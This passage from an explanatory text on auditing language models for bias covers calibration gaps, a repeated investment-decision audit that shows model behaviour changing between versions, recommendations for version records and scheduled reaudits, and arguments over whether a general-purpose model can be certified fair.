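| Fine-tuned | 70% | 7.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries of caseworkers' notes | 69% | 2.1 points | 2.5 points |

Fine-tuning tripled accuracy and widened the gaps in true positive rates, and the summaries then narrowed those gaps. But the test data included only about 70 people, and with four men for every woman, perhaps 14 were women. If four women reached a given level of housing, one prediction would change their true positive rate by 25 percentage points. The study is a useful example of the method, but it can't establish that summaries make predictions fairer.

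Auditing a model for calibration requires numerical scores. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) obtained these from language models for whether people in US census data earned over $50,000. Two models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, gave Black people lower scores than white or Asian people with the same chance of a high income. The other models did not show such striking differences.

### The same audit 13 months later

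All these results describe a model on the dates it was tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and their names signalled gender and origin. Each run covered 216 founder profiles 25 times.

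Of the four models from 2025, only a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The table shows some of its effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| Difference between founders | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
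| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of nine such effects found that the pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005). No single effect changed significantly when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample and corrected for multiple tests. So there is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but not about which bias changed. The prompts were identical, and the run five weeks later showed no detectable further change. The cause is unknown because the 2025 responses do not identify the model that produced them.

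The largest effect across the models was the preference for elite universities, which appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch. University is not a protected attribute, and an investor might defend the preference, but it shows how a bias can persist while its form changes. Among founders whom DeepSeek's models funded, the elite advantage fell from about €30,400 in the 2025 model to €9,400 in its 2026 successor, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. But the gap in the chance of getting any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

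### Version records and repeated audits

Facchini proposes that every response name the model that produced it, and that organisations use a fixed version where the provider offers one. They should also keep the exact prompt and scoring rules, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test. A retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed version record should trigger a new audit. This rule would be stricter than New York City's rule for hiring tools, which allows an audit to serve as evidence for up to a year.

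Providers' promises of notice are a weak substitute. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave three months' notice for a model in the study. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and disclosed this in a changelog.

Version records wouldn't catch every change either. The preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the recorded model name stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation. An organisation therefore also needs to rerun a fixed set of files on a schedule. If the two versions in a pair get different answers 5% of the time, sending 1,000 pairs measures the average gap to within about 1.4 percentage points, enough to detect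 a large change but not a small one.

Results from one provider's models can't be assumed to hold for another's. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) compares ten models from nine companies and likewise recommends ongoing audits across several providers.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no amount of testing could show a general-purpose model to be fair. A group criterion compares rates in a particular population, and a model that meets it in one population may fail it in another, as the earlier examples of distribution shift showed. A general-purpose model has no single population in which to apply the criterion.

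Different uses of a model also call for different treatment of the same attribute. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's. Removing all information about sex from the model would help with lending but harm medical use. It would also be nearly impossible, because ordinary text is full of clues to the sex of its author or the people it describes.

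Their other objection is that a system made of fair parts can still be unfair. An employer might use one model to summarise résumés and another to choose between the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) generated nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés under different names. The bias was mainly in the summaries' evaluations of the candidates, and it made later hiring decisions less stable. Testing the second model on original résumés would not reveal this.

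Nobody has to certify a language model for every use. If a lender fixes the model version, the prompt and the kind of applicant, it has a decision rule like any other. It can measure flag rates immediately and error rates once it learns the outcomes, although, as with other lending models, it won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) even applies post-processing to closed language models, which users can't retrain.

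Anthis and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend evaluations tied to specific contexts and acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically. Their conclusion undermines a developer's claim that a model is fair, but not a lender's report of the gaps in one well-defined use. The use is no longer well defined if each loan officer writes a different prompt, because the lender is then using many decision rules, and a test of one prompt won't show how the others treat groups A and B.
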